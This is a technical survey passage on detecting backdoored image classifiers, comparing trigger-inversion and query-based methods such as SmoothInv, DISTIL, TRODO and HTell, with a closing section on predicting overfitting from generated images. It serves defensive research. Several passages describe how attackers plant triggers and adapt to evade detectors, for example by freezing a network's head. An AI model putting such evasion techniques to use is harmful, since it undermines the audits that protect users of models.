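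Using the suspect network to make its own test images carries another risk. If an auditor synthesises an image of the attacker's target class, adding the trigger may be the quickest way to reach high confidence, and the supposedly clean image could then contain it. This is less of a problem when the auditor needs images of the source classes, as in Xiang and colleagues' test.

Some searches don't need recognisable images. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) describes a detector that can start from an image of a random class or from noise. It looks for a masked change to the image that maximises the activations of the network's internal units, because some of these units tend to have unusually high activations in backdoored networks.

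### Averaging over noise

Sun and Kolter (2023) showed in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* that one clean image can be enough to recover a working trigger. They reasoned that a backdoored network has learned the trigger as a feature of the target class, so changing an image step by step to raise the network's score for that class should make the trigger appear. With an ordinary network, this produces adversarial noise instead. But earlier researchers had found that the same procedure tends to produce recognisable features of the class when the classifier is robust to adversarial perturbations.

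Sun and Kolter's method, SmoothInv, gives the suspect network this resistance without retraining it. It adds random noise to the image many times and averages the network's answers:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_\Theta(x + \delta_i), \qquad \delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each $\delta_i$ is a fresh sample of noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, and $N$ is 40. Adversarial patterns that depend on exact pixel values lose much of their effect under this noise, while a sturdier trigger keeps working. SmoothInv then looks for a change $p$ that minimises $-\log G_t(x+p)$, where $G_t$ is the averaged probability of the target class, subject to a limit on the overall size of $p$. It uses no mask and has no penalty to tune. In a second version, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) removes the noise from each copy before the network classifies it.

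Sun and Kolter tried SmoothInv on four backdoored networks with patch triggers. They used the correct target class, averaged over ten starting images, and for each image kept the best result from eight combinations of noise strength and size limit. These are the success rates on other images:

| Pattern | TrojAI polygon | 30-by-30 square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's trigger | 100.0% | 54.0% | 99.3% | 79.7% |
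| Neural Cleanse, one image | 12.2% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same search without noise | 36.0% | 54.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| SmoothInv with diffusion model | 72.0% | 83.2% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| SmoothInv without it | 88.0% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with Neural Cleanse is a little unfair, because Neural Cleanse was meant for a larger set of images. The noise clearly helped, especially with the polygon. The diffusion model made the results worse in all four cases. Sun and Kolter say this is because the attacker's trigger worked less well after the diffusion model had processed the image.

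SmoothInv also put its patterns in sensible places, drawing the nine-pixel and one-pixel triggers in the top left corner, where the attackers had put them, and green marks resembling the polygon on the foreground object. For the nine-pixel trigger, starting from a completely white or black image gave patterns that worked 100% of the time, so the auditor needed no photograph in that case. However, SmoothInv reconstructed the 30-by-30 square poorly. It returned scattered patches of colour, though these worked much better than the real trigger and so were still a good demonstration of a weakness.

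SmoothInv identifies the target class by checking whether a pattern transfers to other images, because its fixed size limit rules out looking for the smallest trigger. In all four networks, the pattern that Sun and Kolter made for the true target class worked on other images, while patterns for ordinary classes barely did. They present this as a possible basis for a detector and leave building one to future work. Results from four backdoored networks don't show how often such a detector would raise false alarms on clean ones.

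Sun and Kolter also tested SmoothInv against an attacker who knows about it. They trained a network to misclassify images with the nine-pixel trigger but to classify noisy copies of those images correctly. This lowered the trigger's success rate from 99.3% to 92.6%, and SmoothInv still found patterns that worked 88.8% of the time. The same training lowered the one-pixel trigger's success rate from 79.7% to 45.8%, so an attacker might not think the training worthwhile.

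### DISTIL, step by step

Two years later, *DISTIL*, by Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, combined added noise with a search inside a diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and removes a little of the noise at each step until a picture is left. Classifier guidance, a common way to control the result, uses a classifier's gradients to push the picture towards a chosen class at each step. DISTIL uses the suspect network as that classifier.

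The auditor picks a source class $s$ and a target class $t$. At step $k$, the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image $\mu_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$, which describes its uncertainty about the proposal. DISTIL changes the proposal to

$$\tilde{\mu}_k = \mu_k + \Sigma_k \nabla_{x_k} \log \frac{f_t(x_k)}{f_s(x_k)} + \lambda_1 \eta_k,$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the network's probabilities for the two classes. It then draws the next image at random from a normal distribution centred on $\tilde{\mu}_k$.

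The middle term steers the search toward images with a higher ratio of target-class to source-class probability. If a change to the image raises the target probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the source probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 6. The gradient points in the direction that raises the logarithm of this ratio fastest, and multiplying by $\Sigma_k$ makes the change larger where the diffusion model is less certain. The last term adds random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled by $\lambda_1$, for much the same reason that SmoothInv adds noise. Mirzaei and colleagues expect it to disrupt brittle adversarial patterns more than planted triggers.

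After 50 steps, the auditor has a finished image, $\delta$. DISTIL accepts it as a candidate trigger if the suspect network, given only this image, assigns the target class a high enough probability, for example 0.95. Otherwise, DISTIL starts again with new noise, up to five times.

Passing this threshold proves very little, because a clean network would give a decent picture of an aeroplane a high probability for "airplane" too. The verdict depends on the next step, in which DISTIL adds the candidate to other images of the source class and computes

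$$\mathrm{Score}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f_t(x+\delta) - f_s(x+\delta)\big].$$

If the network typically gives these combined images 0.90 for the target class and 0.05 for the source class, the score is the difference, 0.85. The network's overall score is the highest score among all pairs of classes, and DISTIL guesses that the target class in that pair is the attacker's target. Mirzaei and colleagues assume that a planted trigger will transfer to new images much better than a natural shortcut, because the attacker trained the network to output the target class whenever the trigger appears.

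DISTIL describes its method as data-free, which is true only of the part that generates the candidate trigger. Scoring the candidate requires held-out images from the source class. The diffusion model was also trained on about 64 million images, so the auditor relies on data that someone else collected. Because every step uses the suspect network's gradients, an auditor with black-box access can't run DISTIL in this form.

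Trying every pair of classes is slow. The German road-sign data has 43 classes and therefore 1,806 ordered pairs, which at 50 steps each makes about 90,000 diffusion steps before any restarts. Fast DISTIL tries just one source class for each target, which cuts the total to 2,150 steps. It compares the average internal features of the classes and picks the source least similar to the target:

$$s = \arg\min_{y \neq t}\, \cos\big(\phi(y), \phi(t)\big).$$

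Here $\phi(y)$ is the average feature vector for class $y$ in the network's second-to-last layer. The idea is that a pattern must exploit an unusually strong shortcut if it can make the network classify images from the most dissimilar class as the target. However, computing these averages would normally require images of every class, and if a backdoor affects only one source class, that class may well not be the most dissimilar one.

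### Which parts of DISTIL matter

Mirzaei and colleagues removed or replaced one part of DISTIL at a time and measured how many TrojAI networks it still classified correctly. The following figures are averages of their results over the six rounds they used.

| Version | Average accuracy | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.5% | |
| With clean source images during generation | 83.7% | +2.2 |
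| Pixel search instead of a diffusion model, with clean images | 65.9% | −15.6 |
| No added noise | 78.6% | −2.9 |
| Fixed settings instead of tuned ones | 75.9% | −5.6 |
| Fast choice of source class | 77.5% | −4.0 |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | 79.7% | −1.8 |
| Diffusion model trained on LSUN | 76.5% | −5.0 |

The diffusion model matters most by far. Its contribution is larger than the table suggests, because the pixel search had clean images and the full method didn't. The fair comparison is with the version of DISTIL that also had clean images, which beats the pixel search by 17.8 points. The gap was about 10 points in the earliest round and over 26 in Round 11. Mirzaei and colleagues describe the later rounds as harder, partly because some of the networks in them had been adversarially trained to resist adversarial perturbations. They argue that a pixel search on such a network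 may find a pattern that fools clean networks more than backdoored ones.

The added noise helped in every round, but much less than the diffusion model did. The paper also claims that the fast version doesn't sacrifice accuracy, but its accuracy fell by between 2.3 and 5.6 points depending on the round. That loss may be acceptable because the fast version saves a lot of time.

The row with fixed settings is especially relevant to auditors because the full method's settings were tuned on TrojAI's training networks, which most auditors don't have. Without this tuning, DISTIL's average on TrojAI is lower than K-Arm's 80.1% in the same tests, although K-Arm also has a threshold that needs tuning.

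### How well DISTIL detects backdoors

The main comparison was with eleven other detection methods, on BackdoorBench, a public benchmark of backdoor attacks, and several rounds of TrojAI. This table shows some of the results, as the percentage of networks each method classified correctly.

| Test | Neural Cleanse | Best of the eleven others | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 76.4 | 86.3 (SmoothInv) | 94.9 |
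| CIFAR-10, trigger that varies by image | 58.1 | 79.2 (BTI-DBF) | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet warp | 63.7 | 86.8 (BTI-DBF) | 84.4 |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 72.1 | 90.0 (K-Arm) | 82.9 |
| TrojAI Round 11 | 52.9 | 61.7 (K-Arm) | 80.4 |
| TrojAI object detectors | 51.1 | 54.3 (TopoTrigger) | 63.7 |

On BackdoorBench, DISTIL came first in 25 of 33 combinations of dataset and attack. It averaged 88.5%, about 7 points more than BTI-DBF, the next-best trigger-inversion method. The exceptions include the warps on CIFAR-10 and road signs, and one clean-label attack on all three datasets, where BTI-DBF did better each time.

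DISTIL's advantage on TrojAI is much less secure. K-Arm beat DISTIL in three of the six classification rounds, and DISTIL's higher overall average comes entirely from Round 11. Over the other five rounds, K-Arm averaged 83.8% and DISTIL 81.7%. Mirzaei and colleagues say the gap is smaller because TrojAI mostly uses patches. That can't be the full explanation, because on BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 patches DISTIL got 94.9% and K-Arm 75.7%.

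The older methods' scores also vary widely between research groups. The UNICORN team's results work out to 100% for K-Arm on CIFAR-10 patches and 92.5% for UNICORN on warps, while Mirzaei and colleagues report 75.7% and 65.3%. Mirzaei and colleagues used a wider range of network designs, and they tested against 100 different clean networks because BackdoorBench had only one per design. These choices may account for much of the difference. Whatever the cause, a ten-point gap between two methods in one group's tests is weak evidence about which would do better on an unfamiliar network.

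To scan object detectors, DISTIL also guides generation towards patterns that move the predicted boxes into a randomly chosen corner, and its score includes how far the boxes move. It correctly classified 63.7% of these models as clean or backdoored, more than any competing method. If about half of the models were clean, random guessing would get about 50%.

DISTIL can correctly flag a network as backdoored without finding the right backdoor. On road-sign networks, it correctly classified 82.7% to 92.1% as backdoored or clean, depending on the attack, but it identified the right target class for only about 72% of the backdoored ones. It therefore probably flagged some backdoored networks because of a pattern for a class that the attacker had not chosen.

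Repair experiments give better evidence that the recovered patterns are related to the real triggers. Mirzaei and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on correctly labelled images carrying DISTIL's patterns, together with 1% of the clean training data. The attackers' real triggers then succeeded 8.6% of the time on average over ten attacks. Fine-tuning on clean data alone can weaken a backdoor, but the results for one attack, whose trigger coarsens the image's colours, suggest that the patterns also helped. That trigger still worked 97.6% of the time after the same procedure with Neural Cleanse's patterns, compared with 9.0% with DISTIL's and 12.4% with BTI-DBF's.

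### Triggers that a generator is unlikely to produce

A generator's prior is its tendency, learned from its training images, to produce some images much more often than others. The prior keeps DISTIL away from adversarial noise, but it could also keep it away from the trigger, which need not look like a photograph. Qiao and colleagues remark that attackers usually design triggers to be unlike the rest of the data, since this makes the attack more successful. They did not see this as a problem for MESA, because its generator never learns from photographs and can produce a black-and-white checkerboard as easily as anything else.

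In one of Sun and Kolter's experiments, the prior hid the trigger. They planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier, triggered by a 10-by-10 patch of random noise that worked 100% of the time. When they ran SmoothInv's diffusion model on triggered images, it removed the patch along with the noise that SmoothInv had added, because it was trained to remove noise from photographs. The trigger's success rate fell to zero, even at the weakest noise setting. Without the diffusion model, SmoothInv still recovered patterns that worked 64.8% of the time, or 91.2% with a larger size limit.

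DISTIL wouldn't fail in exactly this way, because it doesn't use its diffusion model to clean triggered images. But it does use the model to generate the trigger, and diffusion models learn to remove static. Strong guidance can still push a diffusion model towards images it would otherwise hardly ever produce. The network may also respond to a more photograph-like version of the real trigger, in which case DISTIL can detect the backdoor without reproducing the attacker's pattern. Something like this must happen with warps, because no fixed picture can reproduce a warp, yet DISTIL classified 84.4% of the networks correctly in the CIFAR-10 warp test.

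The choice of generator noticeably affected the results in Mirzaei and colleagues' tests. Replacing the default model with one trained on ImageNet lowered performance by 1.8 points on average. Replacing it with one trained on LSUN, a collection dominated by scenes such as bedrooms and churches, lowered it by 5.0 points on average and by as much as 8.7 in one round. They call both drops modest. The generators also differed in design, so the training images may not explain the whole drop, but an auditor who gets a low score from one generator has good reason to try another. An attacker who knows which generator auditors prefer could look for triggers it rarely produces.

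A prior based on photographs may also cause false alarms from natural shortcuts, such as the grass around cows. A diffusion model can easily draw convincing grass, which a pixel search would probably have trouble doing. If adding grass to pictures of other animals makes a clean network classify them as cows, DISTIL will give the pattern a high score. Mirzaei and colleagues assume that clean networks respond much less to their natural shortcuts. This may be true of most networks, but testing it properly would require clean networks with shortcuts as strong as the grass in this example.

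## Detecting a backdoor without recovering its trigger

Searching for a trigger requires assuming something about the change the attacker made, and a wrong assumption can make the search miss the backdoor entirely. Some researchers instead send the suspect network generated inputs, which need not contain a trigger, and look for a statistical pattern in the responses that is common in backdoored networks and rare in clean ones. It is hard to know which pattern to look for, and the earliest methods learned it from examples.

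### Query images learned from thousands of networks

Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, trained a detector on whole networks. Each training example was a network $f_n$ with a label $c_n$, which was 1 if the network had a backdoor and 0 if it was clean. Weights are an awkward way to describe a network because their number varies between designs, so Kolouri and colleagues used the network's output scores on a fixed set of query images $z_1, \dots, z_M$. With ten queries and ten classes, each network has 100 scores, which a simple second classifier $h$ turns into a probability that the network has a backdoor.

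The method learns the queries and the second classifier together by minimising

$$\sum_{n} \mathcal{L}\big(h(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)),\, c_n\big) + \lambda \sum_{m} R(z_m).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is high when $h$ misclassifies a network, and $R$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Backpropagating from the output of $h$ through each training network to the query pixels gradually turns the queries into images for which clean and backdoored networks produce different outputs. Testing a new network then takes one forward pass per query and no gradients.

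The team trained about 2,000 networks for each of four datasets and planted small patch triggers in half of them. They used ten patches in the networks for training the detector and ten different ones in the networks for testing it. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored network above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was close to 1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on German road signs and 0.94 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Learning the queries mattered on the harder datasets. When the team used random noise as the queries and trained only the second classifier, detection still worked on MNIST but was unreliable on road signs and Tiny ImageNet.

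An auditor will rarely have 2,000 suitable networks, but can train some. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a detector on such "shadow models", a method they call Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). Shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect network, so a clean dataset 2% the size of the suspect's training set is enough to train them. The auditor doesn't know which attack to imitate, so MNTD draws the settings for each backdoored shadow model at random from a broad range of attacks, which Xu and colleagues call jumbo learning. They also tried training the detector on clean networks alone and flagging anything unusual, but this worked only in some cases.

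MNTD learns its queries using gradients from the auditor's own shadow models. It needs only the suspect network's output probabilities for ten queries, so black-box access is enough. Its average AUC was 97% across tasks that included image, speech, text and tabular data. Against an attacker who knew the system, a version that sets part of the detector randomly during the audit and retrains the rest reached an AUC of about 90%.

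Both methods can only learn what separates the two groups of networks in their collection. The test patches in *Universal Litmus Patterns* were new, but they were the same size as the training patches and, like them, moved images from one source class to one target class. A detector trained on such networks has seen no examples of what a warp or a colour filter does to a network. Xu and colleagues report that MNTD did generalise to attacks outside its jumbo distribution, but in a later test by another group, described below, it did little better than guessing.

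### Pushing unfamiliar images towards a class

An auditor can also start from a theory of what a backdoor does to a network, instead of learning a pattern from a large collection. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, which describes TRODO, an earlier method from some of the people behind DISTIL. TRODO is based on what they call blind spots, regions where a backdoored network confidently assigns a class to out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike anything in its clean training data. When the team added real triggers from eight attacks to such images, the backdoored networks became much more confident about them.

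An auditor doesn't have the trigger, so TRODO looks for the blind spots with adversarial perturbations. It takes an out-of-distribution image $x_i$ and records the network's highest class probability. It then changes the image in ten small steps, following the gradient, to raise that probability as far as it can within a fixed limit $\epsilon$ on the total change. If $x_i^*$ is the result, the network's score is the average rise over $n$ images:

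$$S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_c f_c(x_i^*) - \max_c f_c(x_i)\Big].$$

Mirzaei and colleagues use a network known to be clean to set the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. With ten classes, they assume that the network's highest class probability on an unfamiliar image starts near 0.1, and they choose the smallest $\epsilon$ that raises the average to 0.5, a rise of 0.4. If the same $\epsilon$ took a suspect network from 0.1 to 0.8, the rise would be 0.7. They use the variation in the clean network's scores to decide how large a rise counts as suspicious. No step depends on a target class, so TRODO needs no changes to handle all-to-all backdoors.

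The images work best if they differ from the classifier's training images, but not too much. When the auditor has some clean images, TRODO distorts them heavily by warping, rotating, and cutting and pasting parts of them. If the auditor has none, a variant called TRODO-Zero applies the same distortions to images from Tiny ImageNet.

This approach has an advantage when the attacker has adversarially trained the network to resist perturbations. Such training can hide the weaknesses that other detectors look for, but it normally uses perturbed versions of the training images, so the network learns little about resisting changes to unfamiliar ones. In a test cited by Mirzaei and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was more confident about a familiar image than an unfamiliar one 73.5% of the time before any attack, but only 17.4% of the time under attack. Clean networks with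 adversarial training have the same weakness, so TRODO also depends on backdoored ones being even weaker, which only experiments can establish.

Mirzaei and colleagues compare a backdoor to benign overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data perfectly and still predicts new data well. They argue that a backdoored network has overfitted the trigger while keeping its test accuracy, and cite a slight loss of accuracy on clean images as support. The comparison is loose, because the lit pixel in BadNets also worked on new digits and an overfitted rule would not. The slight loss of accuracy is also weak evidence, because wrongly labelled training images could cause it in other ways.

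They also prove a result for two simple models, a linear one and an approximation of a two-layer network. If $n$ clean images and $m$ images with trigger $t$ go into training, the model's sensitivity to small perturbations grows at least in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{n}\,\lVert t \rVert,$$

where $\lVert t \rVert$ is the size of the trigger. This supports the general idea, but it promises least when the attacker poisons few images or uses a faint trigger. It also doesn't cover the deep networks that people actually audit.

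Mirzaei and colleagues ran their main test on equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, using five image datasets and eight kinds of attack. The table gives the average percentage of networks that each method classified correctly.

| Method | All-to-one, ordinary training | All-to-one, adversarial training | All-to-all, ordinary training | All-to-all, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
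| Neural Cleanse | 55.0 | 49.4 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| K-Arm | 65.0 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 47.7 |
| MNTD | 58.1 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 21.1 |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| TRODO | 90.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

TRODO lost only a few points on adversarially trained networks, while MM-BD, the best older method on ordinary all-to-one networks, fell from 79.3% to 62.1%. The all-to-all figures for Neural Cleanse and MNTD are strange, because a detector that called every network clean would get 50% on a balanced set, far more than 23%. Badly placed thresholds might explain this, but TRODO's very large lead over those two methods on all-to-all backdoors is hard to trust.

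TRODO's accuracy depends on choices that an auditor would struggle to check. Raising the target confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 networks from 91.0% to 81.0%, but at 0.7 accuracy was 87.5%. The source of unfamiliar images had a larger effect on the same networks, with accuracy ranging from 78.7% for small greyscale pictures of clothing to 96.8% for STL-10, a set of photographs much more similar to CIFAR-10.

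On the first five TrojAI rounds, TRODO classified between 77% and 86% of networks correctly. It was more accurate than K-Arm in two rounds and less accurate in three, but took only two or three minutes per network. In Round 11, it classified only 61.3% correctly; DISTIL later reached 80.4%.

### Starting partway through the network

TRODO still feeds images into the front of the network. In 2023, Fu, Zhang and colleagues, in *FREEEAGLE*, split the network in two, as FeatureRE does, and tested only the back part, which turns features into a label. They reasoned that in a backdoored network, this part must give the trigger's features priority over the ordinary features of other classes, which should slightly raise the target class's probability even when no trigger is present.

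FreeEagle needs no images at all. For each class, it starts from a random list of features and adjusts it by gradient descent until the back part gives that class a high probability. It then records how much probability each of these artificial lists gives to the other classes. If $v_c$ is the average that class $c$ receives from the lists made for other classes, the network's score is

$$\frac{\max(v) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1},$$

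where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the $v_c$. A high score means that one class attracts far more probability than the rest.

Natural similarity between classes interferes with this test. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, the artificial dog features raised the probability of "cat", and the network scored 0.96. One backdoored network scored 3.68, as expected, but another scored only 0.40 because the probabilities of its target class and "cat" were both raised, so neither stood out. Fu and colleagues therefore flag colour-image networks whose scores are far from 1.0 in either direction. This is a practical fix, but the value of 1.0 comes from the clean networks they had, and a dataset with many similar classes might need a different one.

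FreeEagle detected 65% of all the backdoored networks tested, with 4% false alarms, while the best of five rival methods detected 33%. It found 99% of the patch backdoors that affected every class of road sign, but only 62% of the backdoors with a natural trigger, such as a sheep in a meadow. It also works less well when a network has few classes, because an outlier is harder to identify among ten values than among 43.

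HTell, described in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, May 2026), removes the optimisation too. It feeds random features straight into the network's head, the last block before the output. It then averages the probability each class receives and flags the network if the highest average passes a threshold. In a ten-class network, perfectly balanced outputs would average 0.1 per class. An average of 0.6 for one class would make it the suspected target.

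The reason to expect a peak is clearest when the head is a single layer. It gives class $i$ the score

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b_i,$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of features, $\mathbf{w}_i$ the class's weights and $b_i$ a constant called the bias. The target class has to win on triggered images from every source class. Training can help it do so by enlarging its weights or raising its bias, and random features will then land in the target's region more often. If every feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the average score of class $i$ is simply half the sum of its weights plus its bias. For heads like this, HTell is therefore close to an indirect reading of the weights.

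Yu and colleagues tested HTell on 4,850 backdoored networks and 426 clean ones. It detected 99.03% of the backdoored networks with 2.11% false alarms, taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per network. On a smaller part of the same benchmark, FreeEagle detected 35% with 12.5% false alarms and took about nine minutes per network, a much worse result than in its own paper. When the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training images, HTell still detected 43 of 48 backdoored networks.

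HTell needs no images, but the team had to use 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the kind of random numbers, the statistic and the threshold for each network design. With the wrong kind of random numbers, detection on one design fell from 96.8% to 62.5%. Clean-label and all-to-all backdoors may not produce a single peak, so for these the team used a variant that compares the whole set of averages with that of clean networks. This variant detected nearly all of them but can't identify a target class.

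The method failed worst against an attacker who knew about it, trained a clean network, froze its head, and then planted the backdoor by retraining only the earlier layers. Detection fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on road signs, while clean accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Moving the probes back by one block restored detection to around 90%, although the attacker could respond by freezing that block too. FreeEagle's experiments suggest that freezing more blocks eventually makes the backdoor ineffective. When Fu and colleagues confined a backdoor to roughly the first ten layers of a road-sign network, its attack success rate dropped to about 5%.

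In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026), Yu, Fang and colleagues present DFBScanner, a companion method to HTell that sends no inputs and looks for unusual weights and biases in the final layer. They found that backdoors affect this layer differently depending on the network design. Some raise the target's average weight, some raise its bias, and some change only the shape of the weight distribution, so DFBScanner combines several measures. It detected 97.17% of backdoored networks with 0.95% false alarms, in about a millisecond. That is nearly as good as HTell on a similar benchmark, which suggests that most of what HTell detects is already visible in the final layer's weights. Both studies have the same first author, and each team tested its own method.

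These methods differ in how far they are tests of behaviour.

| Method | What the auditor feeds in | Where it enters | What the suspect network must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Litmus Patterns | Learned images | The front | Output scores |
| MNTD | Learned inputs | The front | Output probabilities |
| TRODO | Distorted images with perturbations | The front | Output probabilities and gradients |
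| FreeEagle | Optimised features | The middle | Weights and gradients |
| HTell | Random features | The head | The head's outputs |
| DFBScanner | Nothing | Nowhere | Final-layer weights |

FreeEagle and HTell test how the head of the network responds to features supplied directly to it. The front part of the network may be unable to produce those features from any image, so a strange response to them may never occur in practice. Both methods can also miss a backdoor confined to the front part, because the head can still look normal. HTell can fairly be called a query method, but someone who can only submit images and read labels can't use it.

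### A score with no trigger to test

Suppose HTell flags a road-sign network because of a high average for class 17, and the supplier denies having planted a backdoor. If the auditor had recovered a trigger, anyone with a copy of the network could paste it onto new photographs and count the mistakes. Without a trigger, they can't run that test. The high average alone doesn't establish that the network has a weakness, since nobody has seen the network misclassify an image.

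A clean network can also get a high score. For example, its final layer might favour one class because that class had far more training images. TRODO does produce altered images, but they don't prove that a network has a backdoor either. Each perturbation is made for one heavily distorted picture, which may have no correct label, so a confident classification is not clearly a mistake.

If a platform scanned 10,000 uploaded networks and 100 of them had backdoors, HTell's published rates would give about 99 correct detections and 209 false alarms, so roughly two thirds of the flagged networks would be clean. The platform might reasonably hold the flagged networks for further checks, but it would have poor grounds for accusing the people who uploaded them.

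HTell and FreeEagle can at least shorten those further checks by identifying a suspected target class. An auditor can then run a slow trigger search for that class instead of all 43. If the search finds a pattern that makes the classifier assign new images to that class, the auditor can show the pattern to the supplier. If it finds nothing, the score may have been a false alarm, or the search may not be able to represent that kind of trigger.

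## Using generated inputs to detect overfitting and memorised data

Buyers of a network may want to know whether it will do as well on new images as the supplier claims, or whether someone could extract private photographs from it. Generated inputs can help answer three separate questions. The first is whether the network does worse on new data than on its training data. The second is whether its developers have tuned it to a public test set, which would make its published score too high. The third is whether it stores particular training examples. A network can have one of these problems without the others. If developers train 500 versions and publish whichever scores best on a public test set, the score will be a little too high even if every version generalises well, and any of them may still store a few training photographs.

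### Predicting test error from generated images

Developers normally measure the gap between training and test error by setting some images aside before training. An auditor who has the training set but no unused images could instead train a generator on that set and treat its output as new data. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, tried this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs the generator with a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Their generator was conditional, like DeepInspect's, so every image came with a label.

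The auditor samples $N$ labelled images $(\tilde{x}_i, \tilde{y}_i)$ from the generator, at least as many as the training set contains, and computes

$$\hat{g}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde{x}_i) = \tilde{y}_i\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier and the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. This is simply the classifier's accuracy on generated images, and it serves directly as the prediction of test accuracy.

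Zhang and colleagues used a single pretrained generator for each dataset and classifiers of many designs. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, and got 0.804 on CIFAR-10 and 0.918 on Tiny ImageNet. On DEMOGEN, a public collection of 756 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, they got between 0.928 and 0.995. They also tried the method on six tasks from a 2020 competition to predict the gap between training and test error, and beat the top three teams on four of them. They left out two other tasks, with photographs of flowers and pets, because the training sets were small and uneven and the GAN would have needed much adjustment. This is a limitation for auditors, since people with small datasets are the most likely to have no images to spare for testing.

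The method can overestimate or underestimate overfitting. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of its training images and would mislabel 9% of new ones, so the true gap is 8 percentage points.

| What the generator produces | Error on generated images | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| New images, slightly harder than real ones | 10% | 9 points |
| Four fifths copies of training images, one fifth new images | 2.8% | 1.8 points |
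| Only copies of training images | 1% | None |
| New images, a tenth of them with the wrong label | About 19% | About 18 points |

The second figure is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%. A generator that copies its training set hides the overfitting, because the classifier has already learned those images. The overfitting looks much worse than it is if the generator often draws the wrong class. The auditor can't tell from the percentage alone which kind of generator made the images.

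Some generators copy their training images. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) describes an attack on generators that build an image piece by piece. When given part of a training image to complete, these generators reproduced up to 698 training images in 5,000 attempts. Ordinary sampling produces copies much less often, and an earlier attack on a diffusion model had to generate 175 million images to find 50 copies. But copying may be much more common with small, specialised datasets. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites a study of medical image generators in which one leaked 59% of a small set of angiography images and another leaked 33% of a larger set of knee scans. An auditor who has the training set can at least compare each generated image with its nearest training image and discard those that are too close.

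It is surprising that the method works, because GANs often produce only a small part of the variety in the real data, and the discriminator can often still distinguish generated images from real ones when training ends. To look for an explanation, Zhang and colleagues examined the features that each classifier computes just before its final layer, comparing their average and spread within each class for the training, test and generated images. In classifiers with at least 97% training accuracy, the generated images were closer to the test images than to the training images, although the GAN wasn't trained on the test images. One possible reason is that a classifier processes its training images differently from any other reasonable image, real or generated. Zhang and colleagues know of no theory that fully explains the result, and they suspect that the method won't work for every network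 design.

The accuracy of the predictions also depends on how the GAN is trained. Randomly cropping and flipping the real images during GAN training, but not the generated ones, made the predictions noticeably worse for classifiers trained without cropping and flipping. The predictions for other classifiers hardly changed.

### Newer synthetic test sets

Image generators have improved greatly since 2021, and some newer methods don't need the classifier's training set. *GenSyn10* (2026) is a ready-made collection of 60,000 generated images from three generators, in the same ten classes and at the same size as CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 label up to 96.86% of them correctly without further training, so the images are recognisable. However, a lower score could mean either that a classifier has overfitted or that it performs poorly on the style of generated images.

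A few real labelled images can help to separate these explanations. Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, divide the space of possible inputs into small regions and compare the classifier's loss on real and generated examples within each one. With unlimited samples, and in simplified notation, their result is

$$R_{\text{real}} \;\geq\; R_{\text{gen}} - \sum_i p_i\, d_i,$$

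where $R_{\text{real}}$ and $R_{\text{gen}}$ are the average losses on real and generated data, $p_i$ is the share of real data in region $i$, and $d_i$ is the average difference in loss between a real and a generated example there. If a classifier errs on 12% of generated examples and the weighted differences add up to 5%, its true error is at least 7%. A better generator makes the differences smaller and the bound tighter. With few real examples, however, nobody knows the shares $p_i$, so Hoang Thanh and colleagues estimate them from the generator, and a poor generator can then spoil the bound that was supposed to allow for its faults. They tested the method on simulated and tabular data, so it still needs testing on images.

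In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) examined both the typical case and the worst one. They used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used four modern image generators to produce 32,200 counterparts from the captions. They trained 90 network designs on the generated images and tested them on both generated images and photographs. The two error rates were positively correlated, with $r^2$ as high as 0.92 for one generator. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because an audit usually uses generated images to test a network trained on real ones.

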